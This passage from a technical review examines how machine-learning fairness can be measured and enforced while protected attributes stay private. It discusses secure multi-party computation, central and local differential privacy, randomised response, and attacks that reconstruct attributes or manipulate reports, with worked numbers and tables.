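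Training takes several orders of magnitude longer than it would without encryption. The models whose accuracy Kilbertus and colleagues report would also take longer to train than the table shows, because they took about 15,000 training steps each, whereas ten passes through the Adult data take only 2,560. At the same speed, 15,000 steps would take roughly two and a half to four hours on each dataset. This is still practical for a model that a lender retrains every few months.

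They measured accuracy with an ordinary program that imitated the fixed-point arithmetic. On these datasets and an artificial one, accuracy stayed within 4% of that of the unencrypted method of Zafar and colleagues. COMPAS, the hardest case, had seven protected attributes, one of which applied to only ten people in the training data. As the constraint tightened, the model tended to give everyone a negative prediction, which treats all groups equally but is useless. The unencrypted method did the same, but only under tighter constraints.

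### When the assumptions fail

The privacy proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest. A vendor that breaks the rules could, for example, add 5 to its share of a count, which would raise the result by 5 without the regulator noticing. Protocols with active security include checks that catch such changes.

Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFair*, measured what these checks cost. Their protocols audit a finished model, keeping both the model and all the test data secret, and they count actual decisions, so shrinking the weights doesn't help. They ran the audits with two servers and with three:

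| Audit | Servers | Semi-honest parties | Parties that may cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit model, 200 people | Two | 3.3 s | 239 s |
| Credit model, 200 people | Three | 1.4 s | 6.4 s |
| Image model, 56 pictures | Two | 98 min | 11.9 hours |
| Image model, 56 pictures | Three | 30 s | 199 s |

With the image model, classifying the pictures took nearly all the time, and measuring fairness added little. Pentyala and colleagues argue that an audit can use the stronger protection because it can tolerate delays that a live service can't.

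If the vendor and regulator in *Blind Justice* collude by adding their shares together, they can read everyone's attributes without anyone else knowing. Even with a third server, two may be enough to do this. In one of the schemes Pentyala and colleagues use, each server holds two of the three shares of each secret, so any two servers can reconstruct it. With additive sharing among ten organisations, all ten would have to collude, but the computation would be slower.

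False inputs are harder to deal with, because active security makes a party follow the procedure but doesn't stop it from entering false data. During training, the vendor enters people's other data itself, so it could alter their incomes, and the protocol would then enforce fairness on records that don't describe the real applicants. Certification is safer because people send their data directly to the regulator, which can check it. However, people can still misstate their race, which the regulator can't check because it never sees it.

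### Faster protocols since 2018

*Blind Justice* (2018) builds on SecureML, a two-party system from 2017. *Wildest Dreams* (2024), a review of secure training, reports that ABY3, a three-party system, trains neural networks 55,000 times faster than SecureML. For linear and logistic regression, *Adam in Private* (2021) reports that another system, BLAZE, achieves a further improvement of 50 to 2,600 times and also provides active security. Because *Blind Justice* trains a logistic regression, a three-server version would probably be much faster than the original.

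These speedups depend heavily on the test. *Wildest Dreams* also reports that SecureNN, another three-party system, is 79 times faster than SecureML on a local network. Together, the two figures would make ABY3 about 700 times faster than SecureNN. But the same review reports that a later system, Falcon, is 4.4 times faster than ABY3 and 6 times faster than SecureNN, which would make ABY3 only about 1.4 times faster than SecureNN.

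Much of the speedup also comes from assuming that most of the servers are honest, which *BLAZE* (2020) explains can make the computation several orders of magnitude faster. To rely on this assumption, a vendor and a regulator would need to find a third organisation that won't collude with either of them.

Recent methods are practical for small models. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three parties trained a biomedical model for 20 passes in about 20 minutes, or 45 minutes on a network one-fifth as fast. In another test, the encrypted version estimated the share of diseased cells with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary version. *PrivFairFL* (2022) applies secure computation to group fairness in federated learning, where the training data stay with many holders.

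### A protocol for hiring

Some organisations already use these methods on real data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council measures pay gaps by gender and race without seeing any employer's figures. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes how LinkedIn computes fairness metrics on encrypted data.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for checking hiring systems that are already in use. Computer scientists, legal researchers and staff from the Spanish job platform InfoJobs developed it together. The legal researchers and InfoJobs first wrote separate lists of requirements. The computer scientists and InfoJobs then worked out a design between 2024 and 2025 with the legal researchers' advice, and InfoJobs built it.

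The legal requirements determined who could collect the data. The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor hiring systems after release, but it permits them to use sensitive data for detecting bias only during development. After release, the remaining legal basis is explicit consent under data protection law, and candidates can hardly refuse freely when the employer asking them is about to judge them. The company also wanted metrics for combinations of attributes, minimum sample sizes, charts that recruiters could understand, and software that fitted its existing systems.

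In the resulting design, an independent third party asks for the attributes after candidates know whether they got the job:

1. The job platform sends each candidate to the third party's page under a pseudonym.
2. The candidate gives their attributes or declines. The third party records −1 for anyone who declines.
3. The third party splits each value into two shares, sends one to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original.
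4. The two parties jointly calculate fairness metrics for each group, leaving out the −1s.

The employer receives a share for every candidate, so it can't tell who declined. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines whether enough candidates would take part. If few do, the results become imprecise, so the design includes a margin of error. For example, if 10 of the 25 participating members of a group were hired, the group's hiring rate is 40%, give or take about 19 percentage points.

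In the method of He et al., a third party briefly sees every attribute, which brings back part of the problem with Veale and Binns's third party. In *Blind Justice*, people split the values themselves. He et al. also assume that both parties are semi-honest and don't collude, and they rely on the employer for the hiring outcomes.

In a test, the system processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates in about 46 minutes. However, the company acted as the third party itself and used only ages and genders that candidates had already given it. The test therefore shows that the calculations can handle a large platform's data, but not that two separate organisations could run them as quickly or that candidates would trust the arrangement. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, mostly spent connecting data sources and designing the dashboard. Helping staff interpret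 the results was harder than calculating them, partly because European law sets no fixed threshold for discrimination.

The published results can also reveal the attributes hidden in the secret shares, because multi-party computation doesn't limit what anyone can infer from its output. The dashboard allows daily monitoring of individual job offers. Suppose an offer has 25 candidates, 10 of them recorded as women, and one more person enters the data overnight. If the proportion of women rises from 40% to 42.3%, the employer knows that the new candidate is a woman. A minimum sample size doesn't prevent this, because the groups of 25 and 26 can both be large enough to publish.

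## What does a finished model reveal, and can differential privacy limit it?

Encrypted training keeps people's protected attributes secret during the computation, but the vendor still receives the finished model. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) argue that multi-party computation therefore provides the wrong guarantee. It ensures only that the vendor learns nothing beyond what it can infer from its own data and the model, and the model may reveal a good deal.

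Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training records that determine that boundary. If those records include race, a vendor that receives the model can read the race of everyone in them, however securely the parties trained it. This is true even if race is unrelated to the rest of the data, so the vendor could not have guessed it.

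The logistic regression in *Blind Justice* is less exposed, because it has one weight per feature and stores no records. But Jagielski and colleagues point out that models can leak people's race without using it as an input, and that other researchers have recovered training data from neural networks.

A newer proof suggests that such leaks are hard to rule out. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) shows that an attacker with an extremely reliable test of whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) can also list actual training records. With 10,000 training records, the test's false positive rate must be below about one in 100 million. For a standard mathematical model of training, the paper also proves that if an algorithm is accurate on every possible population, an attacker can recover a fixed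 share of its training data on some of them. The attacker in this proof designs the population, so the result doesn't show how much a typical lender's model reveals.

### Privacy for one attribute

Jagielski and colleagues propose training the model with differential privacy, applied to the protected attribute alone. Let I be everyone's other data, including their actual outcomes, and let S and S′ be two lists of people's groups that differ for one person. A training procedure M is private in this sense if, for any set O of possible models,

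P(M(I, S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(I, S′) ∈ O) + δ

δ is a small allowance for failure, which Jagielski and colleagues set to one in ten million in their experiments. When δ is zero, researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy. Suppose the vendor thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman belongs to a protected group. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 73% if ε is 1, or 52.5% if ε is 0.1.

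The guarantee covers only what the model reveals because of a person's own answer. As with other uses of differential privacy, the vendor can still infer race from general patterns, such as a postcode where everyone is of the same race.

The definition also leaves people's other data unprotected. This is harmless while the model stays with a vendor that already holds those data, but it could expose them to others if the vendor later shares the model.

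This is central differential privacy, in which one party, here the regulator, holds the true attributes and adds noise to the output. The regulator and vendor could also run the noisy training inside a multi-party computation, which would protect the attributes during and after training.

### Adding noise to the counts

The first of Jagielski and colleagues' two algorithms adapts the correction method of Hardt and colleagues. The vendor trains an ordinary classifier without the protected attribute, and the regulator then adjusts its decisions for each group. Suppose the classifier approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default in one group, but 60% and 15% in the other. If the regulator rejects a random quarter of the first group's approved applicants, that group's rates also fall to 60% and 15%, which satisfies equalized odds.

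To find the best adjustment, the regulator needs only the number of people with each combination of group, actual outcome and predicted outcome. With two groups, there are eight counts. The regulator adds random noise to each count and feeds the noisy counts into a linear program. Changing one person's group changes two counts by one each, so noise with a scale of 2/ε people is enough to hide that person's group. At ε = 1, the noise is typically about three people.

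Three people hardly matter in a count of thousands, but they matter a lot in a count of ten. The cost to fairness therefore depends on the smallest combination of group and actual outcome, such as minority applicants who defaulted. If this cell holds a share q of the m records, the extra gap between the groups' true or false positive rates is, ignoring constants, about

1 / (q × m × ε)

With 10,000 records, ε = 1 and a smallest cell of 1%, this is 0.01, or one percentage point. With 1,000 records it is 0.1.

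The constants turn out to be large. The table applies the full theorem to two groups with ε = 1 and a smallest cell of 1%, for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability:

| Records | People in smallest cell | Extra gap, ignoring constants | Proven limit on extra gap | Proven limit on extra error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 points | None | None |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 point | 51 points | 2.4 points |
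| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 4.1 points | 0.24 points |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.4 points | 0.02 points |

At 1,000 records, the smallest cell is too small for the theorem to apply. At 10,000, the proven limit is too weak to be reassuring, although the noise would usually change a rate in the smallest cell by only about two percentage points. Much of this difference is deliberate, because the linear program allows an extra gap of about 20 points at this size so that noise doesn't rule out an adjustment that is really fair.

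The adjusted rule needs each applicant's group at every decision. Jagielski and colleagues note that US law bars the use of race in consumer lending models. Even where the law allows it, if only a regulator holds the attribute, the regulator would have to take part in every decision, which they think is probably impractical with multi-party computation. Even without noise, the method can be less accurate than the best fair rule because it starts from a classifier trained without regard for fairness.

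### A game between a learner and an auditor

The second algorithm builds fairness into training, and the finished model doesn't need the attribute. Two parts of the program, a learner and an auditor, play against each other. In each round the learner looks for a classifier that minimises

error + Σ λ_k × (violation of fairness constraint k)

The auditor then raises the penalties λ_k for the constraints the classifier violates most. The penalties may sum to at most B. After many rounds, neither side can gain much by changing its strategy, and the final model picks at random among the learner's classifiers.

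Both players use the protected attributes, so both need randomness. The auditor adds noise to the violations it measures. The learner uses the exponential mechanism, which usually picks a good classifier but sometimes picks a worse one.

Extra rounds take more computing time, and with differential privacy they also require more noise in each round, because every round reveals a little more about the attributes. If the whole training run has ε = 1 and lasts 100 rounds, the learner's choice in each round has an ε of only about 0.006.

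Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits are

extra error ≈ B × E
extra gap ≈ 1/B + E
where E = (1/q) × √(G × d / (m × ε))

G is the number of groups, and d measures how flexible the classifiers are. For a linear rule with nine features, d is 10. The limit B trades accuracy against fairness. If B is 10, the guarantee allows an extra gap of 10 points, no matter how much data there is. Raising B to 100 cuts this to one point but multiplies the extra error by ten. Jagielski and colleagues stress that this trade-off appears only when a lender wants privacy, fairness and accuracy together. Without privacy, the lender could choose a large B and run the program for longer.

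The second algorithm also needs far more data. For two groups, d = 10, ε = 1 and a smallest cell of 1%, E is about 4.5 with 10,000 records, which is meaningless because no gap can exceed 1. Reducing E to 0.1 takes 20 million records, while the first algorithm reaches roughly that scale with 1,000. If the smallest cell is 10%, the second algorithm needs 200,000 records.

Part of this loss comes from barring the use of the attribute at decision time. Jagielski and colleagues construct a case in which changing one person's group can shift the error of the best fair rule by an amount proportional to 1/(γ × m), where γ is the permitted gap. If the rule may use the attribute, the shift is proportional to 1/m. With a permitted gap of one percentage point, the first shift is on the order of 100 times larger, so hiding it takes more noise. A ban on using race in decisions therefore makes it harder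 to keep race private during training.

They tested both algorithms on about 2,000 records, each describing a US community rather than a person, to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. The first algorithm gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, and the second did not. They calculate that the second would have achieved the same accuracy and fairness with meaningful privacy on a dataset ten times as large.

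### Small groups lose the most accuracy

Differential privacy has to blur anything that depends on a few people, which often includes patterns specific to a small group. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five fairness methods on versions of six common datasets, running membership inference attacks on each subgroup separately. Differential privacy reliably made the attacks less successful. Accuracy stayed acceptable for some subgroups, but for others, often the under-represented ones, it fell almost to the level of random guessing.

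The fairness methods raised the risk from the attacks in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the method.

*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that a learner with strict privacy and high average accuracy must sometimes be unfair, meaning much less accurate for some groups. High average accuracy can hide this because small groups contribute little to the average. Tightening privacy further can shrink the accuracy gap between groups, but only by lowering overall accuracy.

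### A promise of fairness is also a clue

A vendor can learn something about people's groups just from knowing that a model is fair. Suppose it guesses everyone's gender and finds that the model approves 40% of the people it guessed were men and 20% of those it guessed were women. If it knows that the model approves men and women at the same rate, it can conclude that some of its guesses are wrong.

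*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this helps. The attacker knew everything about the people in the training data except one protected attribute, and had a separate sample of similar people for whom it knew that attribute too. It guessed the attribute for each person in the training data, then changed as few guesses as possible to fit the fairness rule, starting with those it was least sure of.

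They used the Adult census data and two larger datasets from a 2018 survey of Texas residents, one on public health insurance and one on income. A third of each dataset trained the fair model and another third served as the attacker's sample. The table shows the share of people whose attribute the attacker got right when the model satisfied statistical parity, averaged over 100 runs:

| Dataset | Attribute | First guess | Knowing the fairness rule | Estimating the fairness rule |
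| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (45,222 people) | Gender | 81.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Health insurance (98,928) | Youngest quarter or not | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Income (135,924) | White or not | 71.5% | 76.4% | 75.4% |

Most of the attacker's success came from ordinary correlations in the data, and the fairness rule added 1.5 to 4.9 percentage points. The gain was larger when the model had to meet a stricter fairness target. It was very small when the rule covered only people whose actual outcome was favourable, because they were a minority in these datasets. Keeping the rule secret gave little protection, since the attacker could estimate it from its own sample.

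A vendor in *Blind Justice* holds people's other data and can run the model on them, so for this attack it lacks only the sample with known attributes. Ferry and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on a training arrangement in which a third party holds the attributes and tells the vendor whether each trial model is fair. Every answer rules out some of the possible attributes, so the vendor can learn much more than it would from the final model alone. The noise in Jagielski and colleagues' auditor is meant to limit this kind of leak.

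Ferry and colleagues argue that differential privacy cannot stop their correction step. That protection may make the first guess less accurate, but the correction relies on the approval rates of whole groups, which differential privacy is not designed to hide.

A fairness rule may also reduce a different leak. In distribution inference, an attacker tries to learn the make-up of the training data as a whole. For instance, an insurer might work out whether a hospital trained a model mostly on intensive-care patients or on the younger, more varied patients of its emergency department. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, gives the limit

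attacker's advantage ≤ (equalized-odds gap) × W

where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the group make-up differs between the two candidate populations. With a gap of 0.1 and W = 0.4, the advantage is at most four percentage points.

The proof treats the attacker's advantage as the difference in the model's approval rate between the two populations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the model in other ways, such as comparing its accuracy on different groups. In a test on census income data, Naidu's method cut the accuracy gap that attackers exploit from about 15% to under 4%. But the method also trains the model further on data from the other population, so fairness may not explain the whole reduction.

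### Why guaranteed fairness conflicts with pure privacy

A promise of exact fairness can reveal one person's sensitive attribute with certainty. Suppose a model approves 8 of the 20 people in its training data, with exactly equal approval rates for members and non-members of a protected group. An attacker knows everyone's group except that of one approved applicant. Among the other 19 people, 3 of 9 members and 4 of 10 non-members were approved. If the last applicant is a member, both rates are 4 of 10. If not, the rates are 3 of 9 and 5 of 11, which breaks the promise, so the applicant must be a member. A promise to keep the gap below 15 percentage points would have revealed nothing here, because both possibilities satisfy it.

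Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proves a general conflict. If a training procedure satisfies pure differential privacy and always produces a fair model, whatever the population, it can produce only models that give everyone the same answer. The proof has two steps:

1. Pure differential privacy can make a model less likely when the data change slightly, but never impossible. A chain of small changes connects any two populations, so a model that the procedure might produce for one population is also possible for every other. It must therefore be fair for all of them.
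2. By an argument like the one Lechner and colleagues used against cleaned data, any model that accepts some people and refuses others is unfair on some population. Only constant models therefore remain.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues had already published a version for exact fairness in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (2019). Agarwal found an error in the proof but reached the same conclusion with a different argument.

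A learner can escape the theorem if its guarantee is allowed to fail occasionally. Relaxing the fairness target is not enough, since Agarwal's version also covers approximate fairness. Cummings and colleagues themselves describe a learner that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. Agarwal explains that Jagielski and colleagues escape because they allow δ to be above zero. A model can then be possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour, which breaks the first step of the proof. That explains their second algorithm but not their first, which uses pure differential privacy, though only for the protected attribute. The first algorithm's fairness guarantee can fail when the noise is large, with a probability of 5% in the table above.

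The theorem also requires fairness on every possible population, including those in which the model refuses everyone in one group. Agarwal acknowledges that real populations are probably less extreme and leaves open whether the conflict remains for them.

*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for some populations, requiring exactly equal true positive rates rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy requirement. In other settings, privacy and exact fairness can coexist. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) studies a decision-maker that selects applicants with the exponential mechanism. Under certain conditions, some level of privacy makes the selection perfectly fair and still more accurate than choosing at random.

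### Recent methods and data spread over many holders

Jagielski and colleagues mainly protect the sensitive attribute, whereas later methods protect people's whole records. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) describes a method that first trains a private classifier and then adjusts it to satisfy statistical parity, adding noise to the group sizes and to each step of the adjustment. Parity doesn't depend on actual outcomes, so the second stage can use people whose outcomes are unknown, such as rejected loan applicants. With N such people, the distance from the parity target shrinks in proportion to log(N)/√N, compared with 1/√N for the best methods without privacy. Ignoring constants, the distances for 10,000 people are about 0.09 and 0.01.

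Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, get closer to the non-private rate when one party holds all the data. Their method raises the approval threshold for one group and lowers it for the other until the gap in approval rates is within a target α. As the thresholds move apart, the gap changes steadily in one direction. They can therefore add a single random number to the measured gap and read off the smallest shift that meets the target. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the final gap is at most

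α + 1/√N + 1/(N × ε)

The second term is ordinary sampling error, and the third is the error that privacy adds. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, they are 0.01 and 0.0001, so privacy adds almost nothing by this measure. The two terms become equal only when ε falls to 0.01.

This result assumes that neither group is very small. The method uses half the data to set the thresholds, and its noise depends on the size of the smaller group in that half. With 10,000 people, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the noise is typically about 2 percentage points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, but 19 points if it is 1%. Like the method of Say and colleagues, this method uses each person's group at decision time.

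Xue and Yu's main algorithm is for data spread over several holders, such as hospitals that can't pool their patients' records. Each hospital sends noisy results only to a central server, in two steps. First, each hospital uses half of its patients' records to estimate how features relate to outcomes, and the server combines these noisy estimates into a single scoring rule. Each hospital then applies this rule to its other patients to help the server set the thresholds. The single random number doesn't work here, because each hospital would have to release a noisy gap for every possible threshold. Instead, each hospital counts how many patients' scores fall into each half of the scale, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, and sends the server noisy versions of these counts. Each patient appears in only one count per level, and about ten levels are enough for 1,000 possible thresholds,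 so each hospital needs much less noise than if it released 1,000 separate results.

The server gives less weight to hospitals with few patients or very strict privacy. In the step that sets the thresholds, a hospital's weight is proportional to the smaller of N and N² × ε², where N is its number of patients. A hospital with 10,000 patients and ε = 1 gets a weight of 10,000, while one with 100 patients and ε = 0.05 gets 25. The proven limit on unfairness is looser than for a single holder, mainly because the server must use these noisy counts.

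This arrangement protects patients from the central server, the other hospitals and anyone who receives the model, but not from their own hospital, which reads their protected attributes before adding any noise. Patients who distrust the hospital would have to disguise their answers before handing them over.

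## Can people disguise their own answers and still be treated fairly?

People who trust nobody with their protected attribute can randomise their answer before it leaves their phone or browser. This method, called randomised response, began in 1965 as a way to ask embarrassing survey questions. In one version, the respondent secretly flips a coin, answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" on tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal the person's true answer, but the surveyor knows the probability of tails and can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes.

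### How much one answer reveals

The privacy guarantee is local differential privacy. For any two true groups a and a′, and any reported group z,

P(report z | a) ≤ e^ε × P(report z | a′)

Unlike in central differential privacy, nobody else ever holds the true answers.

With two groups, the person's device keeps the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reports the other group. With k groups, the probabilities are

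true group: e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)
each other group: 1 / (e^ε + k − 1)

LinkedIn uses the same formula, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. If ε is 1, the device sends the person's answer unchanged 73% of the time with two groups, but 40% with five. With two groups, if someone is equally likely to belong to either, a report can raise the probability that they belong to one of them from 50% to at most 73%.

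### What the noise does to a fairness measurement

Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, the groups are the same size, and ε is 1. Of the people who report the first group, 73% belong to it and 27% don't, so their approval rate is 0.73 × 50% + 0.27 × 30%, or about 44.6%. The rate for people who report the second group is about 35.4%. The gap measured from the reported groups is therefore about 9 percentage points, while the true gap is 20.

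If p is the probability of keeping the answer and the groups are equal in size,

apparent gap = (2p − 1) × true gap

An auditor can recover the true gap by dividing the apparent gap by 2p − 1, which is 0.46 here. This multiplies both the gap and its random sampling error by 2.2, so the auditor needs almost five times as many people for the same precision. At ε = 0.1 the multiplier is 20, and the auditor needs about 400 times as many.

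When the groups differ in size, the auditor first has to estimate how large they are. If a share q of people report membership and the true share is s, then

q = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s), so s = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Applying the same formula only to approved applicants gives the number of approved members. Dividing this by the estimated number of members gives their approval rate. The table shows the results for 10,000 people with ε = 1 and the same approval rates as before. The errors are standard errors, in percentage points.

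| Group's share of population | Apparent gap (true gap: 20) | Error with true answers | Error after correcting noisy answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 9.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5.0 | Over 40 |

In the last row, nearly everyone who reports membership is a non-member whose answer the device flipped. The auditor can estimate the group's size only as 100 people, give or take 96, so they can say almost nothing about how the lender treats the group.

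### Training on disguised answers

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove that a model that ignores the reported groups when it makes decisions is exactly fair between them if and only if it is exactly fair between the true groups. This holds for statistical parity, equalized odds and several other definitions of fairness. Fairness between the true groups carries over to the reported groups because the noise makes each reported group a mixture of the true ones, and mixing groups with equal rates leaves the rates equal.

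The equivalence can fail if the model uses the reported group. Suppose the lender above wants equal rates and rejects a random 21% of its approved applicants who report the first group. Both reported groups then have an approval rate of 35.4%. But some members of each group reported the other, so the extra rejections missed part of the first group and affected part of the second. The approval rates for the true groups are 42.4% and 28.3%, a gap of 14 points that the lender can't see in its own records.

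Exact fairness is also unattainable with a finite sample, and a small gap between reported groups can conceal a larger one between true groups. Mozannar and colleagues therefore train in two steps, each on half of the data:

1. They train a classifier through a game between a learner and an auditor, like the one Jagielski and colleagues adapted, treating the reported groups as if they were true. The classifier doesn't use anyone's group.
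2. They adjust its decisions for each reported group, as Hardt and colleagues do, but choose the adjustment that equalises the corrected rates for the true groups.

In the example, the second step would reject about 70% of initially approved applicants who report the first group, instead of 21%. Both true groups would then have an approval rate of about 24%. If the lender knew the true groups, it could reject fewer people and reach parity at 30%. Under the adjustment, two initially approved members of the same group can also get different decisions because their browsers randomly reported different groups.

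After the first step, the proven limit on extra errors doesn't depend on ε at all, while the limit on unfairness grows in proportion to

C = (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

For two groups, C is 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. At this stage, stronger privacy therefore raises the limit on unfairness but not the limit on errors. In Jagielski and colleagues' central version of the game, by contrast, both limits depend on ε. The second step makes the limit on unfairness independent of the model's complexity, but it also brings C into the limit on errors, so stronger privacy now weakens the accuracy guarantee too.

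These limits are very loose because their formulas divide by the square of the smallest cell, the share of people with the rarest combination of group and actual outcome. With ε = 1, two groups, a smallest cell of 10% and a million records, the final limit on the unfairness gap is above 7, although no gap can exceed 1.

The method works better in practice than its proof guarantees. Mozannar and colleagues predicted income for the 48,842 people in the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute. At every privacy level they tried, the two-step model was fairer than the first step alone but less accurate. The first-step classifier lost accuracy only when privacy was weak. It stayed accurate at strong privacy because the noise made the reported groups look so alike that the fairness constraint had no effect.

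### Tightening the tolerance

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, offer a simpler remedy that works with many existing methods for training fair models. Let α be the share of people reported in the first group who really belong to the second, and β the share of those reported in the second who really belong to the first. They prove that the true gap is at most τ exactly when

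apparent gap ≤ τ × (1 − α − β)

A lender that tolerates a true gap of 5 points should therefore aim for an apparent gap of 2.3 points in the example with equal groups, or about 1 point if one group is 10% of the population. This is essentially Mozannar and colleagues' first step with a corrected target. It handles two groups and doesn't require knowing anyone's group at decision time, but the lender still needs more data when there is more noise.

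Lamy and colleagues tested this approach on 7,918 COMPAS records, flipping each person's race with a probability of 15%, which corresponds to ε = 1.73. Their models came close to the intended level of fairness. Models that ignored the noise fell far short of it, and a method that first guessed everyone's true race lost much more accuracy. Each result is an average of only three runs.

### Can the noise itself make a model fairer?

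Some researchers skip the correction and train an ordinary model with the randomised attribute as an input. The noise weakens the link between group and outcome in the training data, so the model learns to treat the groups more alike. *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that predicts the more common outcome for each combination of group and other features. If the other features are unrelated to the group, and the same group is always disadvantaged, noise can shrink the gap in acceptance rates but never reverse it.

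That assurance no longer holds when the data contain redundant encodings. In one artificial dataset, a gap of 39 points against one group became a gap of 46 points against the other. On real data, however, the gap fell from 21 to 15 points on COMPAS and from 13 to 9 on records of US law students taking the bar exam. The results were unstable on a German credit dataset that broke the assumption about a single disadvantaged group.

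Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, look for the noise that shrinks the gap most. They minimise the difference in actual outcomes, such as repayment, between the reported groups. For two groups, the best rule for a given ε is surprisingly lopsided:

- Members of the larger group report a group by flipping a fair coin.
- Members of the smaller group report the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1.

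If the smaller group is 10% of the population and the true gap in outcomes is 20 points, ordinary randomised response reduces the apparent gap to 3.9 points and this rule reduces it to 2.3. For more than two groups, a computer searches for the best table of reporting probabilities that meets the privacy limit and keeps a minimum share of reports truthful.

A theorem also links fair data to fair models. It applies to two datasets with the same group sizes, each with a classifier that no other classifier beats on both accuracy and parity. If both classifiers are equally accurate and accept people at the rate at which good outcomes actually occur, the one from the dataset with the smaller gap is fairer. But the lopsided rule changes the reported group sizes. In the example, 53% of people report belonging to a group that contains only 10% of them. The theorem therefore doesn't directly compare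 a model trained on true answers with one trained on disguised answers, and the support for the method comes from experiments.

The new rule gave about the same accuracy as ordinary randomised response on the Adult and law-school data, with gender as the attribute. On the law-school data, it nearly halved the gaps as ε increased. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared the rule, at ε = 1, with two fairness methods that offer no privacy. FairProjection adjusts a finished model's predictions, and FairBalance reweights the training data. The gap below is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

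| Data | Rival | Rival's accuracy | New rule's accuracy | Rival's gap | New rule's gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | FairProjection | 86.1% | 86.1% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS | FairProjection | 68.1% | 68.1% | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| Bank marketing | FairBalance | 84.5% | 90.1% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Student grades | FairBalance | 91.7% | 91.6% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| German credit | FairBalance | 70.4% | 76.3% | 17.2 | 20.6 |

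The new rule does well on accuracy, but a gap of 20 points is hardly fair. An untrusted vendor raises two larger problems. First, both this work and that of Makhlouf and colleagues test models on people's true attributes, which a vendor that receives only disguised answers wouldn't have. Second, noise that hides a gap from the model also hides it from an auditor. In the 10% example, the auditor would have to multiply the apparent gap by about 9 under the lopsided rule to estimate the true gap, and by 5 under ordinary randomised response.

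### People who don't follow the procedure

All these corrections assume that people answer truthfully and then follow the coin toss. *Asking sensitive questions in conservation using Randomised Response Techniques* reviews nine studies that estimated how often respondents broke the rules. On average, about 24% of answers seemed evasive, with estimates ranging from 0% to 65%. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which people worried that others would read an innocent "yes" as an admission. Some of the estimates were negative, which happens when too few people say "yes". With ε = 1, for instance, about 27% of people should report membership even if the group has no members. If only 20% do, the formula estimates the group's size as −15% of the population.

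Software can randomize everyone's answers correctly, but it can't stop people from entering false ones. Lamy and colleagues simulated concealment by one group in law-school data on 3,738 Black and white students, relabeling 20% of that group as the other. Their correction still worked, even with moderate errors in the estimated rate of concealment.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that coordinated lying does more damage. If 100 people out of 10,000 bypass the software and send "yes" where it would have sent "no", the group's estimated share would rise by 1 percentage point without randomisation. The correction for randomisation magnifies the false reports along with the honest ones, so the share rises by 2.2 points at ε = 1 and by 20 points at ε = 0.1. Cheu and colleagues prove that every local method in which people send a single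 round of messages has this weakness, and it can get worse as the number of categories grows. They suggest verifying the software on people's devices, or using multi-party computation instead.

In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) consider the worst case, in which an adversary sees all the training data and can change the protected attributes of any share η of the people. They measure fairness as the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest. They train on the corrupted data and require the accepted members of each reported group to make up at least a set share of everyone in the data, so a few false attributes can't change any group's acceptance rate much.

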